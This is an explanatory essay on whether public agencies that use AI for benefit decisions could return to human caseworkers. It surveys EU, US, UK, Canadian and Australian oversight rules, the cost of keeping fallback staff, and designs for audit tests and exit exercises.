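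Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that human overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use a system in a particular case, and to halt it with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The agency must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, although the Robodebt investigations needed records that were several years old.

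These duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, taking effect six days before the original date, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already in use by the new date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must eventually comply. The original Act gave them until August 2030. The amendment also weakened organisations' general duty to make sure that staff understand AI, so they now only have to take measures to support that understanding. People who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

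An agency could comply fully with Article 14 and have nobody who could decide a claim after pressing the stop button.

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff, issued memorandum M-25-21. It requires high-impact AI systems to have human oversight, trained operators, a route of appeal and, where practicable, a fail-safe. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet the minimum requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Brookings found gaps in agencies' reporting that make it hard to tell how many comply.

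M-25-22, which covers purchasing, does more than the other rules here to prevent lock-in. It directs agencies to seek contract terms on knowledge transfer, clear pricing, and moving data and models elsewhere. These terms would help an agency return work to officials, but they are most useful for switching to another AI supplier. Neither memorandum covers national security systems, such as the classified networks on which the Pentagon used Claude.

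Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 largely removes a ban on using personal data to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. The new rules are already in force, according to *What's 'human in the loop' and why does it matter*, an article by Zaizi, a company that builds software for government. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* says the ban remains for decisions that use especially sensitive data. Health records fall into that category, so the stricter rule should still apply to many disability claims. In *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, the law firm Kennedys advises organisations to watch for further legislation on what counts as "meaningful" involvement.

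In return for this freedom, agencies must let people challenge an automated decision and have a human look at it. This requires very little fallback capacity. If 2% of claimants in the example asked for a human, two caseworkers could handle the resulting 100 cases a week. An office that kept only those two could meet the demand for reviews, but it would need three years to train enough staff to get back to 100 caseworkers.

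In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's advisory guidance, *Accountability*, suggests that agencies consider whether a decision-maker can override the AI system and, where appropriate, has the final say. It also suggests that they consider what records they will keep of the decision-maker's reasoning. It does not cover whether the agency has staff who could take over the work.

### The nearest thing to a fallback rule

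Canada came closest to requiring fallback capacity. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments with higher-impact systems to have recovery strategies and continuity plans in case the system was unavailable. An earlier version called for contingency plans and backup systems, according to the law firm Osler. Neither version mentions caseworkers, and a department could probably meet either requirement with a second server. The wording suits an outage of a few days better than the permanent withdrawal of a system.

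The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed deleting the directive's continuity requirement because the government's security policy already covered continuity. The government amended the directive in June 2025 after that review, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A separate directive on security also sets general continuity procedures for departments. The proposal's reasoning is fair if those procedures lead departments to plan for deciding cases by hand. But a general rule about interruptions gives departments no particular reason to check whether their staff could still do that.

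Other parts of the 2023 directive are more useful for reversal. The directive covers systems that assist a decision as well as those that make one, whereas the American rules for high-impact systems apply only when the output is the principal basis for the decision. At the two highest of its four impact levels, a human must make the final decision. Departments must keep a copy of every released version of a supplier's software and have the right to test it. Investigators could then rerun old cases even if the supplier had since changed the product. But a company that runs a large language model on its own servers might refuse to hand over a copy.

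The impact levels take account of whether a decision's effects on the person concerned can be reversed. Effects at the third level can be difficult to reverse, and those at the fourth are often irreversible. But a system could have a low rating because each decision is easy to correct, even though the department could no longer work without it.

The directive also requires training so that employees can review, explain and oversee the system. The European and American rules have similar aims, but neither they nor the directive requires staff to practise working without AI.

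| Condition | Rules that address it |
|---|---|
| Staff in practice | No direct rule; Britain's right to human review requires a few people |
| People able to train others | None |
| Written procedures | None specifically for deciding without AI; Canada's continuity plans could include them |
| Usable records | EU logs, Canada's duty to document decisions, Australia's advice on recording reasons |
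| Legal power to stop | The EU stop function and the US duty to discontinue |
| Contracts that allow exit | US terms on moving data and models, Canada's copies of software |
| Reserve money | None |
| A political body willing to act | Canada's Treasury Board must approve systems at the highest impact level, but no rule can make a body willing to stop one |

Employment law, budget rules or an agency's own policies may narrow some of the gaps. But an agency could follow all the rules in the table and still not keep enough people to do the work.

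### Is the reserve worth its cost?

The main objection is that a government would pay every year for capacity it might never use, which would reduce its savings on salaries from using AI. If the AI system is more accurate than the officials, people may also get worse decisions when officials handle their cases to keep up their skills.

Keeping 50 officers in the example instead of 20 costs another £1.2 million a year and would keep about 151,000 cases out of the backlog in an emergency. If the office has a one in 20 chance each year of having to switch the system off suddenly, the extra officers prevent about 7,600 delayed cases a year on average, at roughly £160 each. That seems good value if the delay would leave claimants without rent money. If the chance is one in 100, the cost rises to about £800 per case, which is harder to justify. Nobody knows the real odds, since the Data Justice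 Lab could not establish how often governments cancel these systems. At either probability, the true cost is somewhat lower because the officers also decide cases in ordinary years.

Governments already pay for many things they hope they will rarely use. Cities pay firefighters for the hours they spend waiting, but fires happen often enough that voters remember why the service exists. A reserve for reversing AI adoption might go unused for 20 years, which would make it an easy target for cuts. In a similar case, the US government handed out most of the N95 masks in its emergency medical stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced them when Covid-19 arrived.

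Without attention, a skill also deteriorates faster than a store of masks. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars by the mid-2000s, because satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary. It brought the training back in 2015, partly out of concern about attacks on the satellite system. A basic navigation course costs little compared with a ship, but a benefits office returning to human decisions needs enough people to handle thousands of cases a week.

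Military reservists, who have other jobs and train for part of the year, may be the best model for keeping caseworkers in practice. An agency could move some caseworkers to other teams and have them decide claims by hand for three weeks a year. For 30 people, this would cost about £69,000 a year in staff time, compared with £1.2 million for keeping them on casework full time. Nobody has tested whether three weeks would be enough, and their new teams would be short of staff if the agency called them back to casework.

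An agency can also reduce the number of people it needs by deciding beforehand which cases can wait. If 2,000 of the 5,000 weekly cases in the example are reviews of existing awards, the office could extend those awards and use its staff for new claims. If it had kept 50 officers, about 44,000 new claims would be waiting after nine months, instead of 122,000 claims and reviews. The office would still have 78,000 reviews to do later, and some people would receive money they no longer qualified for. Idaho accepted a similar cost when it held people's home-care budgets at their highest past level. The office would need legal authority to extend awards, which would be much easier to obtain before an emergency than during one.

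## How could a government test whether it can still go back?

An agency may list its caseworkers as the fallback for an AI system without knowing whether they could still do the work. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), which is mainly about financial firms, calls a fallback "fictional" if the organisation has let its manual process lapse, even if the risk register still lists the fallback.

No government appears to have published a full test of this kind for an AI system it relies on. Several have tried parts of one, and researchers and campaigners have proposed others.

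### Comparing work with and without AI

A 2026 essay in Social Europe, a politics magazine, proposes a "dependency index". An institution would regularly test its staff without AI and track the gap between what they can do without it and what they can do with it. According to the essay, almost no institutions record this gap. Most measure output, which AI keeps high while staff lose their skills.

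As Heydari's example showed, this gap can widen while both scores fall. It also widens when a better model raises the assisted score, even if the staff are as good as before. An agency should therefore publish both scores. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) suggests that if both rise, staff may be learning from the AI, but if the assisted score rises while the unassisted score falls, fallback capacity is eroding.

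Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues warn that a low score on a test taken without AI may reflect a missing tool rather than a lost skill. The agency should therefore give staff only the ordinary software they would have if the AI were actually withdrawn.

The agencies with the best AI may be the least able to work without it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model organisations whose staff use an automated checker to help find errors. The organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors, compared with 86.8% for the one with the weakest. But the organisation with the best checker stops giving its staff routine practice, so when the checker fails they catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% at the other organisation. These figures are simulated, and most of the difference disappears as staff retrain. *Managing the Human Fallback*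 (2026) also finds, in a model of a firm, that more reliable AI reduces the incentive to preserve workers' skills. If these models are right, the agencies that most need to test how well their staff work without AI will be the least inclined to fund such a test.

### Approval, retirement plans and expiry dates

Green, whose survey of human oversight policies found them unreliable, proposes a rule with two stages. In the first, an agency must justify its use of an algorithm in writing. It must rule out unacceptable uses and consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show by experiment that the algorithm improves their decisions and that they can oversee it. Green suggests running these experiments first with members of the public, who are easier to recruit, and then with the officials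 who would use the algorithm.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the system. Cities could follow the model of a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. Departments must publish a report on the technology, which the council discusses at an open meeting. US state and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final decision takes the comments into account.

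Green's rule would show, before anyone depends on a system, whether officials can oversee it, but not whether they could replace it five years later. If the experiments also included officials working without the algorithm, the results would give later tests a baseline.

Karanicolas argues in *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that agencies should include retirement strategies in their plans for AI. Organisations tend to overestimate what AI can do and are reluctant to abandon systems they have paid for. Karanicolas doesn't specify what a strategy should contain, but one written before deployment could set the error rate at which the agency would retire the system and name the people who would take over. Writing it would reveal gaps while the agency still had the staff to fill them, though the agency wouldn't know whether the plan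 worked until someone tested it.

A sunset clause ends permission to use a system on a set date unless someone renews it. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, recommends sunset clauses for public-sector AI that poses a high risk to human rights. Parliament and regulators could require re-approval after a fixed period, so an agency would have to show that its system was still lawful and effective.

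If re-approval covered only the AI system, it would show little about whether the agency could go back to human decisions. By the renewal date, the agency might have so few caseworkers that refusing permission would stop people's payments, leaving Parliament little choice but to renew. Parliament could avoid this by making renewal depend on a recent test of whether staff can do the work without AI, with the first test due before the agency cuts any staff.

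### Letting people decide some of the cases

In parallel running, an agency keeps its old process going beside the new one and compares the results. Amsterdam did something close to this from April to July 2023, when it piloted Smart Check, an algorithm that selected welfare applications for investigation, and had an employee check the selections. One of the city's aims was for the algorithm to outperform its caseworkers, but Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found that it was still biased and no more effective than they were. The city abandoned Smart Check, which was easy because caseworkers could carry on as before.

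Parallel running usually ends once an agency trusts the new system, so it can't show whether staff lose skills later. An agency could instead have people decide a random share of cases for as long as it uses AI. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a random control group to check its model for flagging risky requests for benefit advances. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. That comparison doesn't show whether the model is better than experienced staff at choosing cases, or whether staff could go back to choosing them.

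*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen half, the judge received risk scores and a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. The recommendation came from a fixed formula rather than a modern AI model. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation somewhat more often when the judge saw it, but the judge made about as many mistakes as without it.

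Nobody can normally tell whether a judge was wrong to require cash bail, because nobody knows what the person would have done if released without it. Random assignment still allowed the researchers to compare the judge's error rates with and without the recommendation. The result suggests that the court could withdraw the tool with little loss of accuracy. However, the trial did not test how well a judge would decide without the tool after relying on it for years.

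Measuring a skill takes far fewer cases than preserving it. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, uses a model in which workers gain skill from cases they work on themselves and lose it when they only approve the AI's output. For skill to stay constant, the share of cases they work on must be:

h = γ / (γ + φπ)

Here γ is the rate at which skill erodes, φ is the rate at which people learn, and π is the share of cases in which the AI fails. Suppose people learn ten times as fast as they forget. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, they need to work on half of all cases. If it fails in only 1%, they need to work on 91%. The share rises because of the model's assumption that people learn less from their own cases when the AI rarely fails. Training on well-chosen difficult cases might preserve skill with much less work.

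### Drills in other fields

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation already require regular practice. Gan and Gan explain that a licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every three months. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming normal duties. Operators also take an annual operating test and practise responding to abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the relevant type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

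Governments also rehearse for cyberattacks. UK Government Security's *Government Cyber Security Policy* requires public bodies to exercise their response plans at least once a year. In NATO's 2026 exercise, about 1,800 people from 34 countries spent seven days defending digital versions of their own countries against a team of NATO hackers, according to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026). Ireland's team included staff from its health service, whose hospitals had to go back to paper without warning when a ransomware attack crippled its computer systems in 2021. The NATO exercise tested how well specialists protect computers, so a government that wants to test reversal still has to find out how well everyone else works without them.

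A discussion exercise is a cheaper test. An Australian government guide, *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026), recommends that three to five people spend an hour talking through an AI scenario. They might discover that nobody knows who is allowed to switch a system off, but they can't learn from a discussion whether staff would decide claims correctly once it was off.

To test whether it can still go back, an agency needs to run an exit exercise, in which it switches the AI system off for a fixed period and staff do the work. British financial regulators require firms to set an "impact tolerance", the maximum disruption to a service that can be tolerated, and to show that they could stay within it in a severe but plausible scenario. Shelby would add a limit on errors, because an AI system can keep answering on time while its answers get worse. A benefits office could set a maximum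 waiting time and a maximum error rate.

An agency could use outages as a smaller test, at no extra cost, by recording which work stopped and what staff did instead. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions of two to three hours in September 2026. Most offices can wait three hours, though, so this would reveal little about how they would cope for three months.

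### A test for one benefits office

The office in the earlier example receives 5,000 cases a week and has kept 50 caseworkers who decide cases by hand. Suppose that before the office adopted the AI system, caseworkers decided 90% of cases correctly and each completed 50 a week.

Once a year, the national audit office chooses 690 new claims at random and mixes them, unmarked, into the normal work of all 50 officers, about 14 each. The AI-assisted process handles the same claims separately so that the office can calculate its dependency index. Two assessors from outside the agency, such as retired appeal judges, work out the right answer to each claim without knowing what the officer or the AI system decided. A third assessor settles any disagreement.

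The number of claims depends on how small a fall in accuracy the government wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level, each round needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 682

The 1.96 sets the significance level, the 0.84 sets the probability of detecting the fall, and the terms in the second bracket measure how much the two scores vary by chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, which rounds up to 690. Detecting a fall of only two points would take more than 3,800 claims in each round.

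Every two years, the audit office also orders a one-week exit exercise. Staff don't know the date in advance. The office switches off the AI system, and its 50 officers decide as many of the week's cases as they can, starting with the most urgent.

| What is measured | Standard | Result that halts further adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in the 690 claims | 90% correct, as before AI | A fall of 3.5 points or more |
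| Quality of reasons, in the same claims | The share of adequate letters before AI | A statistically significant fall |
| Speed, in the exit exercise | 50 cases a week for each officer | Fewer than 45 |
| Appeals against decisions made in the exit exercise | The share overturned before AI | None automatically, but a rise leads to an investigation |

The limit for accuracy is a fall of 3.5 points because chance affects the measured score. A five-point limit would miss a real five-point fall about half the time. A 3.5-point limit would catch it about 80% of the time, and would cause a false alarm in fewer than one round in 40 if accuracy had not changed.

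Assessors should count wrongful refusals and wrongful awards separately. Otherwise, an officer who refused everyone would appear excellent at spotting ineligible claims. A random sample of claims may also contain few of the rare problems that matter most, such as forged payslips. Gan and Gan recommend planting known errors in files that someone has already checked. The audit office could add a separate set of these files, without counting them towards the 690.

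Assessors judge the reasons by checking whether each letter identifies the deciding facts, applies the right rule and responds to the claimant's evidence. Speed matters because, at 40 cases per officer, even a full staff of 100 could clear only 4,000 of the 5,000 weekly cases. The limit of 45 allows for a slow first few days.

Comparing appeals requires the larger number of decisions from the exit exercise. If one in ten claimants appeals and three in ten of those appeals succeed, 690 decisions would lead to about 21 successful appeals, too few for a useful comparison. The exit exercise could produce 2,500 decisions, which would lead to about 75 successful appeals.

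The office needs to run the first round of the test before it introduces AI and compare every later round with that one. If it compared each year only with the year before, accuracy could fall by two points a year for five years without any single drop reaching the limit.

If the office fails the test, it must not use AI for new kinds of cases or cut more caseworkers until it passes. It should usually keep its existing AI system running, because the people who would take over have shown that they aren't ready. After a second failure, it must return enough cases to officers to rebuild their skills.

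Narrowly passing the test may not be enough either, because skills can keep fading while recruits train. Gan and Gan give an example in which an organisation loses 10% of its capability each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To stay above its minimum throughout, the organisation has to start 37% above it.

At a salary of £40,000, the officers' time for 690 claims costs about £11,000. If two assessors work at the same speed for the same pay, their time costs another £21,000. Senior assessors would cost more, but the annual test would still cost far less than the £1.2 million a year that the office pays to keep 50 officers instead of 20.

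### How tests can mislead

An office that knows the date of a test can cancel leave, revise the manual and bring in its best people. The test then measures how well the office performs after preparation, which may be useful but shows little about how it would respond to a sudden court order. Relying on volunteers would also skew the result, because confident officers are more likely to come forward. In the example, all 50 officers therefore take part in the exit exercise, and none of them knows its date beforehand.

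People may also take more care when they know someone is testing them. According to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, caseworkers at the department receive a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases without seeing the scores. The audit office can hide its test claims among ordinary ones in the same way, but only if officers still decide some cases by hand. Officers who only approve drafts would notice any case that came without one.

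Small samples can be falsely reassuring. With 100 claims in each round instead of 690, the office would have only about a 19% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, and might report that it found no significant decline.

A successful trial in one office doesn't show that a whole government could stop using AI at once. One office can borrow caseworkers from its neighbours, but those neighbours will have none to spare if they lose the same system on the same day. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes how a US export-control order in 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate them from American users, so it had to cut off everyone without warning, including users in Britain. To test whether it could cope with a similar shutdown, a government would have to add up the staff in every agency's fallback plan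 and count each person only once. If ten offices each planned to borrow the same 20 caseworkers, they would have 20 people between them rather than 200.

Sunset clauses can turn into routine renewals. The US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Legislators may have judged the powers worth keeping, but by then agencies had also built their work around them. Requiring new test results at each renewal would at least give legislators specific evidence to examine.

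Agencies should not judge the results of their own tests. The US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand, but Gan and Gan report that a 2016 government audit found the regulator was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes an independent authority that answers to Parliament and can enforce audits. Such an authority would need people who can judge benefit claims, and it will eventually struggle to find them if agencies stop training caseworkers.

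The annual test in the example takes each officer less than two days. An agency that can't spare that much time almost certainly couldn't take all the work back. Some agencies may say they can't spare the staff for a test. In FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, said that cuts had left too few resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks.

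### Is it fair to the people whose cases are used?

Suppose the AI-assisted process decides 95% of claims correctly and officers decide 90%. If the officers' decisions took effect in all 690 test claims, about 35 more people would receive a wrong decision. Some might lose money they needed for rent because the government was testing its staff.

The office can avoid most of this harm by comparing the two decisions before it sends either to the claimant. If they differ, a senior officer decides. With these error rates, the decisions would differ in 35 to 104 of the 690 claims. A few people would wait some days longer, so claims from people in urgent need should go first.

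An exit exercise is harder to make fair because its purpose is to see what happens without AI. If the 50 officers decide 2,500 cases, about 125 more people will receive a wrong decision than with the AI-assisted process, and about 2,500 others will have to wait. Once the AI system is back on, the office could run all the week's decisions through it, correct the mistakes and pay any money owed. Fewer errors would then reach an appeal, making appeals a less useful measure. The office should still correct the mistakes, because the annual test already measures accuracy directly.

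The Dane County trial also affected real people. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier paper on the trial, reports that a Harvard University ethics board approved the research. It also reports tentative signs that the tool led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky. Random assignment may therefore have affected who had to pay bail.

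Medical researchers often defend random assignment by saying that nobody yet knows which treatment is better. This argument suits a new tool like the one in Dane County, but it doesn't justify giving people a process the government already knows is less accurate. The case for an exit exercise is that a small, temporary harm to some claimants could prevent much greater harm if the system had to be switched off for months. In the office that had kept only five officers, for example, new claimants would eventually wait almost two years.

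That argument is stronger if the government keeps the burden small and shares it fairly. It should choose claims by lottery so that the burden doesn't always fall on the same neighbourhoods, and tell all claimants that tests take place. Letting people opt out would respect their wishes but could make the results less representative. An elected body could settle these questions openly at Green's second stage. When it approves an AI system, it could also approve the tests, including how much delay and error they may cause.
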